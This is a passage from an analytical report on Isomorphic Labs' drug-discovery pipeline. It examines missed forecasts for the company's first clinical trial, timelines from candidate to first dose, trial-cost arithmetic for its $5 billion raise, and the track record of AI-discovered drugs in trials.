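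The explanation also depends on what "preclinical" means. Loosely, it covers any laboratory test of a possible drug. Isomorphic was almost certainly doing such tests before January 2025, so Hassabis would have had no reason to present them as a goal for the end of the year. Strictly, it means the formal safety studies that a company does on a chosen candidate before a human trial. Reaching that stage would have been a milestone, but it is unclear whether Isomorphic did so in 2025. In December of that year, Legal Tech Monitor (2025) described the company as still moving "toward preclinical and eventually clinical testing", but this is weak evidence because the site covers legal technology and may have used the term carelessly.

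Hassabis most likely meant human trials when he spoke in Davos. Whether he had good grounds for the forecast depends on how far the company's programs had progressed.

### What the company has disclosed about its pipeline

Hassabis's figure of more than 20 programs appears to cover internal and partnered work. Novartis could account for six of them, and Lilly and Johnson & Johnson each have several targets. If Lilly and Johnson & Johnson had three each, Isomorphic would have roughly ten programs of its own. Isomorphic has not published the split or said how many programs have produced a drug candidate.

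The internal programs are in oncology and immunology. According to SCI, Hassabis gave the Financial Times a different list in January 2025: cancer, cardiovascular disease and neurodegeneration. Isomorphic may have dropped the last two, or he may have been describing long-term interests. Immunology would be a practical choice for early trials because companies can often test such drugs on healthy volunteers first.

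Isomorphic Labs said in November that "positive preclinical results" from these internal programs and from work with partners were "setting the stage for clinical entry". Without the data, it is hard to know what "positive" means. It could mean that a molecule shrank tumors in mice, or that it blocked its target in a dish of cells, which is a much earlier step on the way to a human trial. A clean result in a formal safety study would be the most relevant to the timetable, but the company has not claimed one.

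Isomorphic has not named a target, a candidate or a regulatory filing in its funding announcements. In May, Hassabis refused to identify the first drug or the disease it would treat. In the autumn, Jaderberg's fifth-anniversary post described one target only as "Target D", although 新智元 wrote that the company's molecules would soon move into clinical trials. In its February report on IsoDDE, Isomorphic tested the engine's predictions on the proteins NKG2D and cereblon, but did not say it was developing drugs against either.

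*Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the alliances with Lilly and Novartis concentrate on mutated proteins that are common in pancreatic, lung and colorectal cancers. These could include KRAS, a protein that drives many tumors of all three kinds and that chemists for decades considered impossible to drug. However, the article does not name KRAS, and other proteins could fit the description.

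AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, wrote in an undated article that no public registry listed a trial sponsored by Isomorphic. Jaderberg's statement on 2 November that the work was still preclinical is better evidence that no trial had begun by then. The lack of a registry entry would be weak evidence that none began in the following weeks, because American law doesn't require companies to register phase 1 trials, although many do. The Food and Drug Administration also keeps applications to start trials confidential unless the company discloses them.

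The first Isomorphic-designed drug tested in people could also belong to a partner such as Novartis. The partner would probably file the application and register the trial in its own name, and might not mention Isomorphic in the registry entry. Hassabis's remark about submissions presumably concerned Isomorphic's internal programs, since drugmakers normally handle their own filings.

### From candidate to first dose

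Once a company has chosen a candidate, it typically needs 12 to 18 months to give the first dose to a person. The table shows the usual steps for a small molecule. The durations are rough industry norms, and they add up to more than 12 to 18 months because several steps overlap.

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up | Chemists find a reliable way to make kilograms of a compound they had made in grams | 3–6 months |
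| Animal safety studies | Toxicologists find a tolerable range of doses, then run formal studies in two species | 6–9 months |
| Manufacturing for people | A plant makes a batch to the purity standards for human use and checks that it stays stable in storage | 4–8 months |
| Application | Staff compile the results, manufacturing records and trial plan | 2–3 months |
| Review | The regulator and an ethics committee decide whether the trial may start | 2 weeks to 2 months |
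| Opening sites | Hospitals or clinics sign contracts, train staff and find the first participants | 1–4 months |

The safety studies usually determine how soon a trial can start. In a common design, animals receive the drug daily for 28 days, and researchers then observe some for several more weeks to see whether any damage heals. Pathologists examine dozens of tissues from each animal before anyone can write the final report. Toxicologists use the results to set a first human dose well below the level that harmed the animals, often a tenth of the equivalent human dose or less.

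A bad result at this stage can delay the first trial by a year. If the drug damages the animals' livers at doses close to what patients would need, the team may have to switch to its second-best molecule and repeat most of the work. Manufacturing can also cause delays, for example when a larger batch contains an impurity that the toxicologists never tested.

Regulators ask for fewer animal studies before the first trial of a drug for advanced cancer because they accept more risk for these patients. Biologics often take longer than small molecules to reach trials because the manufacturer must first create a stable cell line that produces the drug.

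Regulatory reviews are short by comparison. An IND in the United States involves a 30-day wait, and Britain has become faster. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, Isomorphic Labs noted that rules in force since April 2026 include a 14-day assessment route for phase 1 trials. It also cited a government figure showing that commercial trials take an average of 122 days to set up, below the official target of 150. Setting up a trial therefore takes much longer than the regulator's assessment. A specialized clinic with healthy volunteers already registered can begin within weeks, while a cancer hospital has to wait for suitable patients.

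Given these durations, Isomorphic would normally have needed a candidate by the second half of 2024 to meet the first forecast and dose someone by December 2025. Perhaps it had one that later failed, or perhaps it had none and Hassabis underestimated how long it would take to find one and prepare it for a trial. The second possibility slightly supports his explanation that he "misspoke", because starting the formal animal studies would then have been a realistic goal for 2025. But it makes Murdoch's July claim of being "very close" harder to defend.

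### What "on track" implies

Hassabis's November statement suggests that at least one program is in the later part of this process, because companies usually start safety studies before they prepare submissions. Isomorphic may not have filed anything yet. "Submissions" could mean full applications to start trials, or the briefing documents companies send to regulators when they ask for early advice.

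If Isomorphic files an IND at the end of December 2026 and the agency raises no objection, the trial could start at the end of January. If the sites then take another one to three months to open, the first dose would be given between late February and late April 2027. If the company files in June instead, the same steps lead to a first dose between August and October. Either schedule could be "on track", since Hassabis did not specify any dates.

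The promise of more to announce in 2027 is just as vague, since it could refer to a first dose, permission to start a trial, the name of a candidate or another partnership. Hassabis did not formally withdraw the end-of-2026 target, but if he had expected the company to dose a patient within six weeks, he would have had little reason to avoid the question on the day of a $5 billion announcement.

### What "AI-first" development could mean

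The release doesn't explain what will make the company's clinical infrastructure "AI-first". Its evidence to Parliament, written to influence British policy, doesn't describe the company's own trial plans, but the requests in it suggest what the company expects to need.

Isomorphic's most developed idea is about choosing patients. It wants hospitals to supply "omics" data, such as genetic sequences, protein measurements and tissue analyses, which it would use to recruit patients, sort them into groups and monitor how they respond. Suppose a drug works only against tumors with a mutation that one patient in ten has. Researchers who needed 20 such patients for a trial would have to test about 200 people. If medical records already listed the mutation, doctors could find the 20 by searching the records. AI models could also look for less obvious signs that a patient is likely to benefit, such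 as a pattern of activity across many genes.

In Britain, this would depend on the connected health data that Isomorphic says the country still lacks.

The company also expects regulators to see more computer-generated evidence. It asked for guidance on how they will treat predictions of a drug's structure, how strongly it binds to its target, and its ADMET properties (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity). It proposed a national commission to write that guidance and questioned whether Britain's medicines regulator has enough expertise to assess AI-designed drugs. For now, predictions can support an application but can't replace the main safety studies.

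Finally, Isomorphic wants trials to produce data for research. It could train its biology models on tissue samples and treatment results from its own trials, while an older drugmaker might collect only what it needs for approval. The research data is perhaps the best reason for Isomorphic to run some trials itself, even if a partner could run them more cheaply.

Isomorphic may not need infrastructure for all three phases. Nolan reported that in 2025 the company aimed to license its internal drugs to other companies after early-stage trials. If that is still the plan, it needs a team that can run phase 1 and perhaps phase 2 trials, and can leave the largest and most expensive studies to others. With $5 billion more to spend, it could keep some drugs for longer.

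### What AI can and cannot shorten

Isomorphic told Parliament that finding a target and a potential candidate takes the industry six years on average, and that AI could cut this to months. Even if that proves right, the time would be saved before the steps in the table. According to Lichtenberg, Fiona Marshall of Novartis thought AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline, but that companies could not use algorithms to bypass human safety trials.

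AI can still save time during development. It can draft parts of an application, search records for eligible patients, predict which hospitals will recruit fastest and check trial data for errors. Computer models of how a drug spreads through the body can also help choose doses.

Side effects take time to appear, which limits how much a cancer trial can be shortened. Researchers often start by giving a low dose to three patients, then watch them for 28 days before giving a higher dose to the next three. If each group takes two weeks to recruit, each dose level takes six weeks, and six levels take 36 weeks. Better patient matching might cut recruitment to one week per group, saving six weeks. If a model's predictions also justified starting two levels higher, the trial would take 20 weeks, but the 28-day waits would still account for 16 of them.

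Later trials involve longer waits. To show that a drug prevents relapses over a year, researchers have to follow patients for a year. AI might identify an early sign in the blood that predicts the outcome, but researchers would first need trials to show that the sign is reliable.

Hassabis said on the 20VC podcast that Isomorphic was working first on chemistry and safety properties, and described regulation and trials as the harder challenge, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* argues that development, not discovery, has been the industry's main bottleneck. Formation Bio has a commercial interest in that view because its business is developing drugs, but the waits in the example above support it. If Isomorphic finds candidates much faster than its rivals, a larger share of its time and money will go on trials.

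### Are the delays a warning?

The delays so far are not unusual for a drug company. One bad animal study or failed batch can easily delay a first drug by a year, and a new company has to build its clinical team at the same time. Jaderberg told Fortune in January 2026 that the laboratory work was difficult and "humbling."

Isomorphic isn't late by the industry's standards. It was five years old in November 2026, and it says an average company would need six years just to identify a target and find a potential candidate. Isomorphic also spent part of that time building its models. A careful company might delay trials to replace an adequate candidate with a better one. Hassabis told Garfinkle, "We don't measure ourselves by one individual program."

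The same comparison casts some doubt on the company's claims about speed. If AI can reduce six years to months, and Isomorphic has more than 20 programs, outsiders could reasonably expect at least one to have reached a trial by now. Dubach wrote that the company leads on computational benchmarks but trails on clinical progress, and other companies have AI-designed drugs in trials. Perhaps Isomorphic chose harder targets, as its partners' comments suggest, or perhaps its engine became good enough only recently. Outsiders can't check either explanation while the programs remain secret.

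The forecasts themselves are a better reason for doubt. In both January 2025 and January 2026, the first trial was supposed to be at most 11 months away. In November 2026, Hassabis would not give a date. One missed target and a second that is likely to be missed would be too little to show a pattern if the company had explained the delays. But Hassabis said he never meant the first target, which is hard to reconcile with Murdoch's comments, and he has not publicly explained why he stopped giving the second.

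The delays are weak evidence about whether Isomorphic's drugs will work, but they are a good reason to discount its forecasts. In November, Hassabis refused to name a date, which may be a sign that he has become more cautious, and a vague statement is at least less misleading than another optimistic deadline. A first trial in 2027 is plausible, but a further delay to 2028 would not be surprising.

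## Could $5 billion pay for "hundreds of drugs a year"?

On the day of the Series C, Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic was trying to build "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year", Dina reported. $5 billion could plausibly pay for the first few hundred if he meant molecules ready to develop. If he meant approved medicines, it would produce only about three at the industry's usual failure rates, or about five if other companies paid for the largest trials.

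The aim has grown since January, when Isomorphic wanted a process that would generate "dozens of drugs each year", according to Lichtenberg's article in Fortune (2026). Isomorphic's technology may have improved enough in ten months to justify the larger number, or Hassabis may have been speaking loosely both times.

### Candidates, trials or approved medicines

The lowest number that counts as "hundreds" is 200, and how ambitious that is depends on what Hassabis meant by a drug.

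He may have meant candidates. R&D World counted 17 active programs at Isomorphic in May, and Hassabis counted more than 20 in November, so the company seems to be adding a few every six months. Choosing 200 candidates a year would be an enormous increase, but not implausible compared with the rest of the industry. Citeline (2026), which tracks drug development, counted 22,940 drugs in development worldwide early in the year, including preclinical ones. The computer work is probably not the main obstacle, since Isomorphic's design agent needed only two to four days for Target D. Chemists would still have to make and test the molecules, and somebody would have to find 200 targets worth pursuing.

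Getting 200 new drugs into human trials each year would be much harder. Companies started roughly 1,900 to 2,000 phase 1 trials in 2023, according to figures published by ITIF (2024), an American think tank. Many drugs go through more than one phase 1 trial, so the number of new drugs was smaller. Isomorphic's designs would make up at least a tenth of the new drugs entering trials across the industry. With 20 to 100 people per trial, 200 trials would require 4,000 to 20,000 participants a year.

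No company has ever won approval for close to 200 new medicines in a year. The main drug center of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 50 in 2024. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, 53 of them in the United States, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The institute expects 70 to 80 launches a year over the next five years, so 200 a year would be more than double the output of all drugmakers combined.

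Hassabis most likely meant drug candidates, including those for partners. Isomorphic Labs quotes him on its website as wanting "a systematic way to discover and design medicines", which does not include testing or selling them.

### How far the money would go in trials

Isomorphic has not published a budget for trials, so the calculation here is this report's own arithmetic, based on industry averages.

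The success rates come from *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*, a review article that gives a drug a 52% chance of passing phase 1, a 28.9% chance of passing phase 2, and an 8.1% chance of getting from the start of phase 1 to approval. These rates imply that about 54% of drugs that begin phase 3 are approved (0.081 ÷ (0.52 × 0.289) ≈ 0.54). Another review, *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, gives a similar overall rate of 7.9%.

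Costs are more disputed. The same review cites an average of about $879 million per new drug, based on data from 2000 to 2018, and an older estimate of $2.6 billion. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites $670.8 million for the three phases of trials. That sum includes failed drugs and the cost of tying up capital for years, so it isn't the price of taking one drug through one phase.

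The economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, who produced the $2.6 billion estimate in 2016, also estimated the average amount companies spend directly on each drug that enters a phase. In 2013 dollars, it was about $25 million for phase 1, $59 million for phase 2 and $255 million for phase 3. American prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2013, so those amounts are about $35 million, $80 million and $360 million in today's dollars.

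Suppose 100 programs enter phase 1:

- Phase 1 costs $3.5 billion, and 52 drugs pass.
- Phase 2 costs $4.2 billion, and 15 drugs pass.
- Phase 3 costs $5.4 billion, and eight drugs win approval.

That works out at about 12 programs and $1.6 billion of trials for each approved drug.

If Isomorphic spent its $5 billion only on phases 1 and 2, it could cover 65 programs. Each program would cost $35 million in phase 1 and have a 52% chance of going on to phase 2, which would cost another $80 million. The average would be $76.6 million per program.

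The table repeats the calculation with two more optimistic sets of success rates. The middle column raises only the phase 1 rate, to the 75% that *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports for small companies' AI-enabled programs. The last column uses the results of an early group of AI-discovered drugs, in which 21 of 24 passed phase 1 and four of ten passed phase 2.

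| | Industry average | Better phase 1 | Better phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 success | 52% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Phase 2 success | 28.9% | 28.9% | 40% |
| Phase 3 and approval | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Programs entering phase 1 for each approval | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Programs that $5 billion carries through phases 1 and 2 | 65 | 53 | 48 |
| Drugs from those programs ready for phase 3 | 10 | 11 | 17 |
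| Approvals if partners pay for phase 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Approvals if Isomorphic pays for all three phases | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With better success rates, the money covers fewer programs because more of them reach the more expensive second phase, but it still leads to more approvals.

Even nine approvals would be spread over many years. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development, so a drug that entered phase 1 in 2027 would typically reach patients around 2035.

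The inputs could be far off without changing the answer. DiMasi's figures came from established drugmakers, and a small company might run cheaper trials. If every trial cost half as much, the $5 billion would still lead to only about 18 approvals in the best case. This estimate also leaves out computing, salaries and preclinical work, which would reduce the number.

At the average success rate, 200 approvals a year would require almost 2,500 programs to enter phase 1 every year, more than the number of phase 1 trials the entire industry started in 2023. Putting 200 drugs a year through phase 1 alone would cost $7 billion annually.

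### What changes if partners pay

Phase 3 accounts for about 40% of the trial costs in the 100-program example, although only 15 drugs reach it. If Isomorphic leaves that phase to partners, it can fund more early programs, which is why approvals rise from three to five in the first column. Nolan described a similar plan in Fortune (2025), in which the company would license out its own drugs after early-stage trials.

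Licensing would also bring in cash. If drugmakers paid an average of $200 million upfront for each of the ten drugs ready for phase 3, Isomorphic would receive $2 billion, enough to take another 26 programs through phases 1 and 2. The $200 million figure is invented, and a real drug's price would depend heavily on its phase 2 results.

The effect is larger for drugs that Isomorphic designs for partners from the start, because trials of those drugs will cost it little or nothing unless it chooses to share MSD's costs.

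Isomorphic could therefore more plausibly design hundreds of drugs a year for other companies than test them all itself. But the drugmakers would have to pay for hundreds more trials from their own budgets, and they would not test a molecule they had no use for just because it was cheaper to design.

### What Isomorphic spends and earns

The company's past spending was far smaller than these sums. It spent £12 million on research and development in 2022 and £49 million in 2023, according to its British accounts, as reported in Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024). Staff costs rose from £7 million to £20 million, and the loss after tax from £17 million to £60 million. Isomorphic reported no turnover for 2023, only $583,000 of operating income from its new agreements with Lilly and Novartis.

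The loss for 2024 has to be estimated. Isomorphic raised £182 million in August 2024 by issuing shares to Alphabet, according to BioPharma Dive, but its net assets rose by only £110 million over the year, according to Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*. The difference suggests a loss of about £72 million, though other items, such as employee share awards, can also affect net assets.

All these figures predate the first outside funding round, and the company has grown much larger since. A loss of £72 million with 125 employees is about £580,000 per employee. At the same rate, a company of 350 people would lose about £200 million a year, or $260 million at $1.30 to the pound, and the Series C alone would last about 19 years.

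The $5 billion won't last that long if Isomorphic carries out its plans. If ten programs entered phase 1 each year and about five of them continued to phase 2, the trials would eventually add about $770 million a year at the costs used above. Total spending would be around $1 billion a year, and the money would last about five years. Another $500 million a year for computing would cut that to a little over three. Whatever remains of the earlier $2.7 billion and any income from partners would make the money last longer.

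Partner income has been small so far. The $82.5 million that Lilly and Novartis paid upfront roughly equaled Isomorphic's annual loss in 2023 or 2024, but would cover only about a month of spending at $1 billion a year.

Ten programs a year would be a reasonable plan for a company with this much money, but "hundreds" means at least 200 a year, 20 times as many.

### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

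No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting that Dina relayed. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a page by IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drugmakers, stated in October that the FDA had approved none.

The answer depends partly on what counts as an AI drug. The FDA does not classify drugs by whether their developers used AI, as IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) notes, and most large drugmakers now use some machine learning. A future "first AI drug" could be a molecule that a model designed from scratch, or one that chemists designed for a target a model had suggested.

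The best-known count of trial results comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who examined the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotechnology companies for Boston Consulting Group. They found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs that had completed phase 1 succeeded, or about 87%. Only ten had phase 2 results, and four of those succeeded.

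The phase 1 result is probably not just luck, because 21 successes out of 24 gives a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 96%, which is above the historical range of 40% to 65%. For phase 2, the interval is 17% to 69%, so the true rate could be much worse or much better than the industry's. BCG compared the phase 2 result with a historical average of about 40%, higher than the 28.9% in the calculation above, and found that the AI-discovered drugs did no better than usual. According to ProMarket, BCG concluded that the overall benefit was positive but modest.

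The sample has other problems. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that many of the results came from the companies themselves, and that "AI-discovered" covered everything from slight help in finding a molecule to a fully AI-driven process. The sample also included existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases. Researchers often already know a lot about the safety of these drugs, which would make phase 1 easier to pass.

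The IQVIA Institute's newer analysis compared AI-enabled programs at small companies with other programs at companies of similar size, and found much the same pattern. The AI-enabled programs had a 75% success rate in phase 1 over the latest three years, well above the rate for the other programs, but their phase 2 success rate was about the same as the others'. Roland cautioned that the group was small and that too few drugs had moved on from phase 3 for analysis. Success rates for the whole industry had not changed.

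The most encouraging single result is for rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and design the molecule. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients at 21 sites in China, patients tolerated the drug well and improved more at higher doses, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. This is some evidence that AI can help find a useful target, although the trial was too small to establish how well the drug works.

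Other drugs have stopped early, for different reasons:

- **DSP-1181** had a good safety record in phase 1, but its developers dropped it anyway. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* uses it as an example of why faster discovery doesn't guarantee progress in trials.
- **VRG50635**, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, did not get past an early-stage trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*. Verge had used AI to identify it.
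- **SGR-2921** came from Schrödinger, a company known for physics-based drug-design software. It halted development in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment, as IntuitionLabs recounts.

None of these drugs came from Isomorphic, and companies began developing most of them before models as accurate as IsoDDE existed. The record is therefore more useful for judging earlier AI methods than for predicting how well Isomorphic's will work.

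### Is molecule design the real problem?

Critics of AI drug discovery argue that most drugs fail because blocking the target doesn't help patients or because the drug harms them, not because chemists designed the molecule badly. In a 2016 analysis of phase 2 and phase 3 failures, Richard Harrison found that companies blamed 52% on a lack of benefit and 24% on safety problems.

The results for AI-discovered drugs fit this argument. Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether the body absorbs it and people tolerate it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target treats the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from the BCG figures that AI is good at producing molecules with good properties but does not yet reduce the risk that the target is wrong.

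Even the phase 1 advantage may be partly due to cautious choices. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programs use familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. An older company that chose equally familiar targets might have done just as well.

Isomorphic would gain more from choosing better targets, which would help drugs pass phase 2, than from designing perfectly safe molecules, which would help them pass phase 1. Assuming partners pay for phase 3, $5 billion would lead to about seven approvals instead of five if every drug passed phase 1 and nothing else improved. It would lead to about 11 if the phase 1 success rate stayed at 52% but the phase 2 rate doubled.

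The biology models and disease research that Isomorphic Labs announced in November suggest that it accepts at least part of this criticism. If the models could predict which targets matter and which patients would benefit, they would improve drugs' odds of success in phase 2.

Isomorphic has published no results to support that hope. Genetic evidence about a target improves a drug's chances, as the company told Parliament, but any drugmaker can use it.

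Better molecule design could also help more than the critics allow. The cancer protein KRAS was a good target, but the first drug to block it directly did not win approval until 2021 because chemists had struggled to find a place on it where a drug could attach. A more selective molecule can also test a target more fairly, since side effects sometimes prevent doctors from giving a dose high enough to work.

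Dubach considers a similar argument about IsoDDE. It can predict how proteins change shape and find hidden pockets, so it might capture biology that earlier systems missed and improve phase 2 results. He calls this "plausible but unproven", which is fair. IsoDDE's benchmark results are strong evidence that it can help chemists target difficult proteins, but the benchmarks don't test whether drugs for those proteins will help patients.

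Isomorphic's other answer is that it is building a reusable platform. Jaderberg told Kravitz that general models break with the "target-specific, siloed approach" of ordinary drug development. A conventional team may learn little from one program that helps with the next, but Isomorphic can use each program's results to improve its models for all the others. According to Sifted, Hassabis hoped in 2024 to cut the discovery stage before preclinical testing from an average of five years to two.

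This is a good argument for cheaper and faster discovery. The growth from 17 programs to more than 20 in six months is consistent with it, though the two counts may use different definitions of a program. The argument applies much less to trials, because each new drug needs its own safety studies, doses and patients. Running 200 programs on one engine would spread the engine's cost across them, but each phase 1 trial would still cost $35 million and each phase 2 trial $80 million.

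The critics currently have stronger evidence, because theirs comes from human trials while Isomorphic's comes from computer tests and unpublished laboratory work. But ten phase 2 results are too few to show that AI can't improve a drug's odds of success, and none of the trials tested the kind of biology model Isomorphic wants to build. The trial record supports both views in Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, which was optimistic that the year's investment would lead to better drugs but "highly doubtful" that AI would cure most diseases within ten years.
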